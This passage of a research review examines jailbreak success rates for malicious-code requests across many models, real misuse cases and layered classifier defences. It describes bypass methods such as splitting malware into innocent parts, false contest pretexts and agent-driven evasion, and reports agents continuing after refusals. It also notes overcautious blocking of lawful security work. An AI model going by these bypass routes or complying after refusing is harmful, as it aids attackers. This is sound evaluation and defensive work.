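CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) has the most useful design for malicious code, because it reports cyber refusals separately and tests two kinds of request. The first kind was 30 single messages about offensive cyber activity, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

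The other kind was ten agent tasks in exploit development, with up to 300 turns each. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with offensive cyber tasks when a request isn't openly malicious. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in coding agents, and it probably also explains Kimi K3.1 Pro's results.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It did fairly well on openly malicious cyber messages, worse on biology, and refused none of the exploit tasks, so a single "safety" score would have hidden these differences.

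For the refusal tests, CAISI left the American models' safeguards on and ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights, much as Artificial Analysis does for its index. CAISI warns that results through Z.ai's own service might differ. It also calls its results a lower bound on misuse, because it used only prompts and did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusal training removed.

Chinese models may have become more resistant to jailbreaks since 2025. According to NIST's summary of CAISI's evaluation that year, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. GLM-5.2 did better against public jailbreaks, but it comes from a different company and was tested on different requests, so the two results don't establish a trend.

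### Closed models differ too

Closed models aren't necessarily secure. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares four closed models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", which FAR.AI defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, at $58 for all subjects and $24 for cyber alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000, though a skilled attacker might do much better. For some of the models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

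In *Proprietary Problems*, a larger study of closed models published by Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) gave 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models, adapting the attacks to the models' answers. The table gives the single-turn and multi-turn success rates for nine of the models, including those whose rates changed most.

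| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

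Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had nearly the same attack success rate on single prompts, about 34 percent. But in multi-turn conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate, so one setting can matter more than the choice between two companies' models.

The study can't show whether conversation itself makes most models more vulnerable and Amazon's Nova models less so, because the single-turn and multi-turn tests appear to use different categories of request. Conley and Chang also included prompts already known to work well as attacks, which could have raised some models' single-turn rates more than others'.

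The multi-turn rate counts individual attacks, and the average conversation contained almost five, so the share of conversations with at least one success is probably higher than the published rate. The published margins of error treat attacks as independent, although attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. With only about 97 conversations per model, small differences, such as those among the five Claude models, mean little. The gap between Nova 2 Lite and Grok is far too large to be due to sampling error.

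Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits from evidence that closed models need extra protection. Conley and Chang acknowledge that they tested models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add, and that they took the success labels from an earlier process without rechecking them. Their rates also cover many kinds of harm, including hate speech and profanity, so none of the figures in the table is a success rate for malicious code alone.

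OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4 percent on chemical weapons and 2.9 percent on biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7 and 6.2 percent. These low rates may not carry over to cyber requests, which more often resemble ordinary work, and Grok 4.5 was at its weakest on cyber in FAR.AI's test.

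### Why a low rate is not a limit on a persistent attacker

A fixed test estimates how often a model fails on requests like those in the test. It can't rule out failures on different requests, and often can't rule out many failures on similar ones. For example, if a model refused all 30 of CAISI's malicious cyber messages, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true failure rate would extend to about 11 percent.

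An attacker can also try repeatedly. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break. If attempts were independent and each had that chance of success, an attacker would need about 231 of them for a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The contest's 4,508 participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each.

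Repeating the same request helps an attacker less than the average success rate suggests. In Arena's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2 percent of runs. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, about 95 percent would have succeeded at least once in five runs, but only 68.3 percent did, because some requests were much harder than others. Across all 15 models, 凤凰网 reports that the success rate rose from about 15 percent for one run to 28.8 percent for five.

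But Arena's five-run figure still leaves out much of what a determined attacker would try, because nobody followed up or reworded a request after a refusal. Kimi K3.1 Pro's jump from 0.3 percent to as much as 99.4 percent came from changing the attack, so repeating plain requests would not have revealed it.

The attacker's skill also matters. Only 1,179 of Gray Swan's participants, about 26 percent, broke any model, but together they did so 157,308 times. The contest's average success rate of 2.8 percent per attempt is therefore much too high for most participants and probably too low for the best.

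Attackers can also choose which model to use. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, they can try Grok 4.5 or download an open-weight model, so the weakest capable model matters more than the average one. FAR.AI makes this argument about closed models, whose providers can at least notice hundreds of failed attempts and fix the weakness. With a downloaded model, only the attacker's hardware limits the number of attempts.

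## Does a counted success produce working code, and have attackers used it?

A jailbreak can count as a success in a test without giving an attacker anything usable. The model may answer without writing relevant code, the code may not run, and code that runs may not do harm in a real setting. Most published success rates measure whether the model refused or whether it wrote code relevant to the request. Nouailles went further and ran some of the code he obtained, but on isolated machines with no victims.

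### JAWS-Bench

The most detailed test of the first three outcomes is JAWS-Bench, which Saha and colleagues published in October 2025. They gave malicious requests to coding agents, which can create files and run commands as well as write text. Their main agent was OpenHands, an open-source framework, and they ran it with seven different language models. The tests used three kinds of workspace, meant to represent attackers with increasing skill:

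- In the empty workspace, the agent received one of 182 typed requests from RMCBench and wrote the program from scratch. The published rates imply that 80 requests named the malicious function openly and 102 described it without alarming words.
- In the single-file workspace, it received one of 100 incomplete malicious programs, also from RMCBench, and had to fill the gap.
- In the multi-file workspace, it received one of 180 malicious projects spread over several files, with the body of one function missing. An uncensored model had written these projects, and the researchers checked them with a code analyser, a malware scanner and their own reading.

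Claude 3.7 Sonnet first judged whether the agent had complied, and then whether its output was harmful. Software checked the harmful output for syntax errors. A second agent, which could read and run the files but not edit them, then tried to run the program in an isolated container. A program passed only if it ran to the end without an error. The researchers compared Claude's verdicts with their own on 100 outputs and found three disagreements. They also checked 50 of the verdicts on whether a program ran and found no mistakes.

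| Workspace | Model | Complied | Judged harmful | No syntax errors | Ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | DeepSeek-R1 | 77.96% | 77.96% | 75.24% | 41.52% |
| Empty | GPT-4.1 | 32.99% | 32.01% | 30.76% | 19.35% |
| Empty | o1 | 24.08% | 22.61% | 16.11% | 10.26% |
| Empty | Average of six | 56.2% | 54.3% | 49.6% | 28.1% |
| Single file | Average of six | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
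| Multi-file | Average of six | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.8% | 31.3% |

Typed requests alone produced harmful code more than 70 percent of the time with four of the seven models: DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and two versions of Llama 3. Code that ran was much rarer. Every percentage in the table is a share of all requests. DeepSeek-R1 produced code that ran for 41.52 percent of requests, which means about 53 percent of its harmful programs ran. The same calculation gives 60 percent for GPT-4.1 and 45 percent for o1. GPT-4.1 refused much more often than DeepSeek-R1, but the harmful programs it did write were slightly more likely to run.

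The denominators have some smaller problems. For the empty workspace, Saha and colleagues averaged the rates for open and disguised requests, although the two groups differ in size. Weighting every request equally would change the three models' final figures only slightly, to 42.3, 20.3 and 10.4 percent. Their published average for this workspace also includes Llama 3 8B, which is missing from the other two workspaces, so the table above gives an average recalculated for the same six models in all three. In the multi-file workspace, the rates for two models fit 182 projects better than 180, perhaps because they include two projects that the researchers later removed.

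Saha and colleagues report that removing alarming words raised o1's rate of harmful output from 18.75 to 64.71 percent, but the second figure is an error large enough to mislead. Their detailed results give 26.47 percent, and only that figure is consistent with o1's average. For GPT-4.1, both sets of results show a rise from 15 to 49 percent.

In the single-file tests, the agents mostly complied but were bad at making the edit, and only 4.3 percent of the requests led to a program that ran. In about half the runs, at least one attempt to replace the missing part failed, and in about 11 percent the agent never fixed the problem.

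In the multi-file workspace, the attacker had already supplied almost the whole program, and the judge counted any completion as harmful, even if the missing function was innocuous by itself. The 74.1 percent success rate therefore shows how willing the agents were to finish someone else's malware and does not measure how much they could produce themselves.

Code that runs without an error may still do no harm. Spyware can collect nothing, for example, or antivirus software can stop it on a real computer. The gap between harmful code and working code also varied by type of program. For adware, 61 percent of requests produced harmful code and 56 percent produced code that ran. For rootkits, which hide deep inside an operating system, the figures were 64 and 26.5 percent. Each agent had one run per request and no human help. A real attacker might get working code more often by reading the error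 message and asking for a correction.

### What agents have changed

Saha and colleagues also sent the openly malicious requests to the same models without an agent. The average rate of harmful output was about 31 percent without the agent and 45 percent with it. The logs suggest that the rate rose because the agent software automatically told models to continue after they refused, and they then recast the task as educational and wrote the program. GPT-4.1 was the exception. Its rate fell from 34 percent without the agent to 15 percent with it, partly because it often stopped to ask questions and had no user to answer them.

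The newest model in the study, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, ran inside OpenAI's Codex agent. It complied with 41 percent of the requests in the empty workspace, but Claude rated only 28 percent of its outputs harmful. For GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, the two rates were almost the same. Newer models may be more likely to respond without supplying what the user wanted, but the different agent software could also explain the result.

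Agents in 2026 can do much more than write a program. In July, *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain* (Palmer, 2026) reported that researchers needed only one prompt to get GPT-5.5 to carry out an attack from beginning to end. In September, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) described how security researchers broke into OpenAI with Claude's help in under 72 hours. Both attacks were research rather than crime, and neither article gives a success rate. Given these attacks, though, JAWS-Bench's figures for working code are likely too low for current models. A clean exit also seems an increasingly poor measure, since an agent may break into a network while writing very little code.

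### Two demonstrations by security companies

Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) describes a test of whether generated code works. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a script to shut down antivirus software when asked directly. GPT-4 refused at first but complied with a reworded request. For the reliability test, Netskope used a different script, which detects whether it is running on a virtual machine. Malware often makes this check because analysts study suspicious programs on such machines. A script passed if it didn't crash and gave the right answer.

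On VMware, a common program for running virtual machines, GPT-4 scored 10 out of 20 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 12. On an Amazon cloud desktop, they scored 3 and 2 respectively. Both scored 18 on an ordinary computer, but a script that always answered "no" would have scored 20.

In preliminary tests, GPT-5 scored 18 out of 20 at detecting a virtual machine on the cloud desktop, an improvement over GPT-4 too large to be chance. Such detection isn't harmful in itself, so the score measures programming ability, not success at producing malware. When Netskope asked GPT-5 for the antivirus script, the model wrote what it presented as a safer version, which did something contrary to the request. A judge that checked only for refusals would have counted this as a success, and one that checked only whether the code ran might have too. Netskope gives this as an example and doesn't say how often it happened.

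The other demonstration drew public disagreement. Cato Networks' *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025) reported that Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the company who had never written malware, had got chatbots to develop a program that steals passwords from Google's Chrome browser. He succeeded with all four systems he tried: ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and two DeepSeek models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers*, he tested the program on a browser he had filled with fake passwords.

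OpenAI replied that the code did not appear to be "inherently malicious" and that nobody had circumvented a safeguard to get it. In the same statement, printed in Forbes' *New AI Attack Compromises Google Chrome’s Password Manager* (2025), the company added that ChatGPT writes code but does not execute it.

Both accounts could be right. A program that reads saved passwords can help someone move their own to another browser, or steal a stranger's if it is run on that person's computer. Cato's test reached the third outcome but could not reach the fourth, because it used only fake passwords. OpenAI's reply is less convincing about the safeguards. If ChatGPT would have written the program in response to a plain request, the elaborate jailbreak was unnecessary, but neither company published that comparison. Cato withheld the full code, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Because Simonovich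 is a threat intelligence researcher, his success is weak evidence of what a complete beginner could do.

### What criminals and governments have done

The best evidence about real attackers comes from the companies that run the models, because they can read the conversations. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) described ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups. ChatGPT refused their direct requests for malicious programs, including keyloggers. The operators instead asked for components, such as code that reads browser data, and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere.

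In this case, a laboratory test would record the refusals as failed attacks and probably leave out the building blocks, since they are not malicious by themselves. A model could therefore have an attack success rate near zero and still be useful to these criminals.

OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the group abilities unavailable from public sources. It reached a similar conclusion about operators it linked to Chinese intelligence, writing that they mainly wanted "incremental efficiency" in writing phishing messages and fixing their tools. OpenAI (2025) also banned Korean-language accounts that had tried to develop malware and systems for controlling it remotely.

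Google has seen attackers pose as security researchers and as students in "capture the flag" contests, in which players legally break into practice systems. One attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that had already been compromised, and Gemini declined. The attacker then described the task as part of a contest and got useful information. The pretext kept working for several weeks. Claims of permission in a Wi-Fi request pose the same problem.

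In an August 2025 report, Anthropic warned that some attackers were using models to carry out operations as well as to prepare them. The clearest early case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a group it suspected was state-backed. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary penetration-testing tools. The agent searched for weak points, broke in, collected passwords and keys, and moved through the victims' networks. People directed the agent and controlled the final download of the stolen data. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

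Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

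These cases clearly reached the fourth outcome. They involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

Google's reports describe a similar change over a shorter time. In November 2025, Google was only starting to see attackers go beyond using AI for technical support. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described AI making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The next edition, in May, described a move towards "industrial-scale" use. Google has also identified an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and believes AI helped to develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that.

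### Who can see the model's contribution

The closest thing to statistics on attackers' use comes from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67 percent) had used Claude to help develop malware, and 80 percent had misused Claude Code. Only 54 had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most of the help therefore came before an attack, but the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

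The 67 percent is the share of accounts whose activity included malware development, whether or not the programs worked, so it is not a success rate. It also does not describe banned accounts in general, because Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk.

A provider can see which requests a user made, which ones the model refused and how the user changed the wording, but it often can't see what happens to the code afterwards. OpenAI, for example, could not verify what the Russian-speaking group did outside ChatGPT. The provider sees more when an attacker uses an agent, because the commands and their results pass through the model. This is probably why Anthropic can describe entire break-ins. Even then, the account may not belong to the attacker. One ShinyHunters affiliate worked for about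 three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer sees nothing.

Outsiders can't check most of this because the logs are private. AI companies also have reasons to publish dramatic cases, which make their models look powerful and their investigators vigilant. However, Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse".

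*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a report from the security group Unit 42, examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on customers' computers. Most of the others were research code, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Seven of the 12 were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, which researchers believe a language model partly wrote. Unit 42 concluded that attackers had not yet managed to use AI to get malware past well-defended systems.

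That conclusion is out of date. The computer records end in June 2025, before the campaigns that Anthropic describes, including the one in which agents rebuilt malware to avoid detection. The sample also leaves out AI-written programs that nobody recognised as such. It is usually hard to tell from finished code who or what wrote it, so the true number could be a good deal higher. Unit 42's figures are better treated as evidence that little of the publicly known "AI malware" was in real use in early 2025.

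### From a laboratory rate to a number of attacks

Suppose someone wanted to estimate the number of attacks that follow from malware requests. A very simple version of the calculation would be:

attacks = requests × share producing working code × share of programs used × victims per program

A test such as JAWS-Bench estimates only the share of requests that produce a working program. If 1,000 people ask for malware and 40 percent get a working program, the number of attacks still depends on how many of those 400 people use it and how many victims each attacks. If one in ten uses it and each attacks 50 victims, there will be 2,000 attacks. If one in a hundred uses it and each attacks five victims, there will be 20.

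Even the second quantity may not hold in real attacks. Researchers usually give every test request equal weight, while attackers concentrate on the requests that work and may split a task into innocent-looking pieces, as the Russian-speaking group did. Some attackers would also have found similar code elsewhere if the chatbot had refused, so the chatbot didn't cause every attack that used its code.

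The providers' case counts don't show how common misuse is. *Threat Intelligence* reports that Anthropic finds misuse through its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public information, so the total depends on how hard Anthropic looks as well as on how much misuse there is. Dividing the 832 accounts by all of Claude's users would give only the share that Anthropic caught, investigated and could describe in detail, because the number it missed is unknown.

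## Which defences lower the success rate?

Adding classifiers around a model has produced the largest measured falls in jailbreak success. Refusal training alone is much less effective against a determined user. The most detailed trials concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results may not fully apply to malicious code.

### Refusal training

Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, and it works well on plain requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of the model without its external classifiers, in seven languages and 16 areas of the company's usage policy. The model gave no harmful help in response to 94.67 percent of the harmful requests, and it refused none of the harmless ones. Adding the system prompt from the Claude website raised the first figure to 99.53 percent, but the model then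 refused 0.34 percent of the harmless requests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that relied on refusal training, and 86 percent succeeded. They had already discarded prompts that failed on a model with no safety training, so refusal training stopped only 14 percent of otherwise workable attacks. The 86 percent figure would be too high as an estimate for jailbreak attempts in general.

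In a newer form of refusal training, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, the model learns to recall a written safety policy and reason about how it applies before answering. This should help with reworded requests, because a policy describes the harm itself and not just the ways people have asked for it. The reasoning takes extra computing time, and it can't establish facts missing from the prompt, such as whether a network's owner has agreed to a test.

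OpenAI's "safe completion" training rewards the most useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part, which gives the model an option between full help and a flat refusal. The "safer version" of an antivirus script that GPT-5 gave Netskope looks like an example. This approach suits dual-use requests, but the model has to withhold the dangerous part consistently. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request and then gave related practical detail, mostly about illegal drugs. In long conversations, it sometimes helped before the user's purpose was clear or relaxed a limit it had already set.

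### Classifiers for requests and answers

Sharma and colleagues put one classifier in front of the model and another behind it. They trained both on artificial examples, in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language describing permitted and forbidden content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, while scaling up the production of restricted chemicals is forbidden.
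2. A model without safety training wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software varied these examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and applying known kinds of jailbreak. A language model also generated new attacks.
4. They fine-tuned two language models on the results, adding a pool of ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

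Sharma and colleagues ran two trials on different versions of the system. In the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively participated, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports produced answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product.

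The second trial used a more practical version, trained on chemical weapons. It cut the success rate from 86 percent to under 5 percent on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The cost of running the model rose by 23.7 percent. Participants in the first trial spent thousands of hours attacking a different version, so these modest increases in refusals and running cost were not measured on the system they tested.

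Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the first trial. Refusal training lowered the success rate only from about 16 percent to 14 percent. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent. The rates probably started so low because participants had changed the questions to get past the classifiers, often until the answers were no longer very harmful.

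### Checks over the whole conversation

If one classifier checks only requests and another checks only answers, both can miss an attack in which the request and the answer each look harmless on their own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this gap, and replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it.

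They then looked for ways to run the check with less compute. In one version, a small classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10 percent of it to a larger one. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reads the main model's internal activity. The table compares all four systems. A jailbreak counts as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

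| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Queries from testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

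The counts in the table are small. Even if the final system were no safer than the earlier design, testers sending 198,000 queries would find at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12 percent of the time. Testers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, less than half the earlier design's rate. This is better evidence of an improvement, but the questions and rewards changed partway through, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

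Getting past the earlier design also made the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the successful methods to a hard science exam, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that someone could find a method that lowers the score less.

A whole-conversation check still misses requests the user made in a different conversation or to a different model. It may also act late. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, the model's cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a set of exploit-writing tasks, but only after an average of 27 turns.

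### Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

A probe is a very simple classifier that uses the activations the main model has already computed. For each token, it calculates:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training so that one odd word wouldn't get a harmless answer flagged. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

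On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers, the probe let through only slightly more attacks than a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a chat model's own signals can reveal harmful requests that an outside classifier misses. But the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. It also depends on one model's activations, so a developer has to train a new probe for each model, and a company that only rents access to a model can't add its own probe.

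In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to the larger classifier. The system then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Testers in the paid trial of the previous version hadn't found one either, but experts outside that trial later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

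Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, which probably overstates the improvement. When they measured the earlier design themselves, its rate was 0.073 percent, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The cost saving is much clearer. If the earlier design added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, the new one would add less than 1 percent.

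### When layers multiply

Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of harmful requests, and either can block a request by itself. The share that gets past both is:

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If the second filter misses half of what the first missed, 5 percent get through. If both miss exactly the same attacks, 10 percent get through and the second filter adds no protection.

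Filters trained on the same examples are likely to share blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues compared how pairs of classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts, and found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The errors of the probe and the classifier were therefore more independent, though not necessarily fully so. An attacker can also search for requests that both filters miss, and an average over past attacks doesn't measure that risk.

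Combining filters can also increase false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless requests, together they could block up to 2 percent.

In a two-stage system, the second filter checks only what the first has flagged, so a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If two independent filters each missed 10 percent of harmful requests, 19 percent would get through, compared with 10 percent for either filter alone. However, the system blocks only requests that both stages flag, so there are fewer false alarms, and the more compute-intensive classifier runs less often. Developers therefore set the first stage to flag far more than they intend to block. Refusal training adds a separate layer, because the model can still decline a request that the classifiers allowed.

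### What carries over to code

A developer can easily apply the training method to malware by writing a constitution for it, as they would for nerve agents, but the results transfer less well.

Universal jailbreaks are a sensible concern with weapons, because a beginner would need correct answers to a long series of questions. Someone who wants a keylogger may need only one program, so a system could resist every universal jailbreak and still supply a lot of malware through narrower ones.

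Lawful and criminal requests also overlap more in computer security. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses** include developing or debugging malware, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual uses** include penetration testing and writing exploits, where permission separates professional work from crime.
- **Low-risk dual uses** include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools already find.
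- **Benign uses** include secure coding and analysing existing malware.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all requests in the prohibited and high-risk groups. A request to crack a Wi-Fi password would probably count as high-risk, because that group includes attacks on passwords. The classifiers also block a large fraction of the low-risk group as a "safety margin", so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through, but a wider margin also blocks more lawful work.

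The overlap makes blocking much more intrusive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that safeguards intervened in just under 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions, about a hundred times the 0.05 percent for the weapons system. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of sessions and the second is a share of queries. The 5 percent also includes interventions for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

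### Cyber safeguards on current models

Fable 5 uses a probe followed by a classifier, like the final weapons system. When they flag a cyber request, the service usually notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. This is less annoying for users than a refusal, and it keeps attackers from using Fable 5's extra ability. But an attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 provides.

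Anthropic tested the safeguards with an automated attacker built from a model without safety training. The attacker had up to 400 turns for each task and could go back and retry after a block. With each model's usual safeguards in place, it completed 5 percent of a set of short offensive tasks with Fable 5, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 73 percent with Opus 4.7. Fable 5 is the most capable of the three, so its lower rate must come from the safeguards.

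Human attackers also rarely succeeded. In a public contest against Opus 4.8, which ran very similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced only two successes, both on simpler tasks. Real attackers would have some advantages over the contestants, who couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale or go back after a block. Testers at 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed. They found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared, as a whole-conversation check should.

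Much of the burden of Fable 5's safeguards fell on lawful users. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complaining that the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code set off the safeguards.

Anthropic narrowed the blocking for Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, where such work more often helps attackers. Fable 5.1 also blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 and resisted the automated attacker about equally well. Anthropic reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers did get one by splitting up the work and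 having a weaker model supply the critical parts. Anthropic argues that the weaker model could probably have produced the exploit unaided. Even if that is true, safeguards on Fable 5.1 could only have checked the parts of the task sent to that model.

Anthropic uses the same approach for its newer models. It runs automated checks on every request to Fable 5.2, and its checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic ran or commissioned most of the tests described here, so independent results deserve extra weight.

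### Retraining after a reported bypass

Many published defences have failed once attackers adapted to them, so a developer needs to be able to repair a classifier quickly. This is fairly simple, because the developer can add examples of the new attack to the training data and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier trained to block a reported attack. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June by placing export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained the classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

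The 99 percent figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report and is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. The fix may also have prevented little harm, since Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Still, the fix shows that a provider can correct a known weakness within weeks if it controls the service.

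### How much effort a bypass takes

UK AISI measures an attacker's effort by how long its expert testers need to find a universal jailbreak, whereas FAR.AI measured it in money. The testers have found a way past every system they tested, but according to the UK government, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an increase of about 40-fold.

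AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak a model rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over about six months. Protection also varied by subject, with jailbreaks taking five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance, and Davies credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards. A developer that has protected its model well against biological misuse may therefore have done far less about malware.

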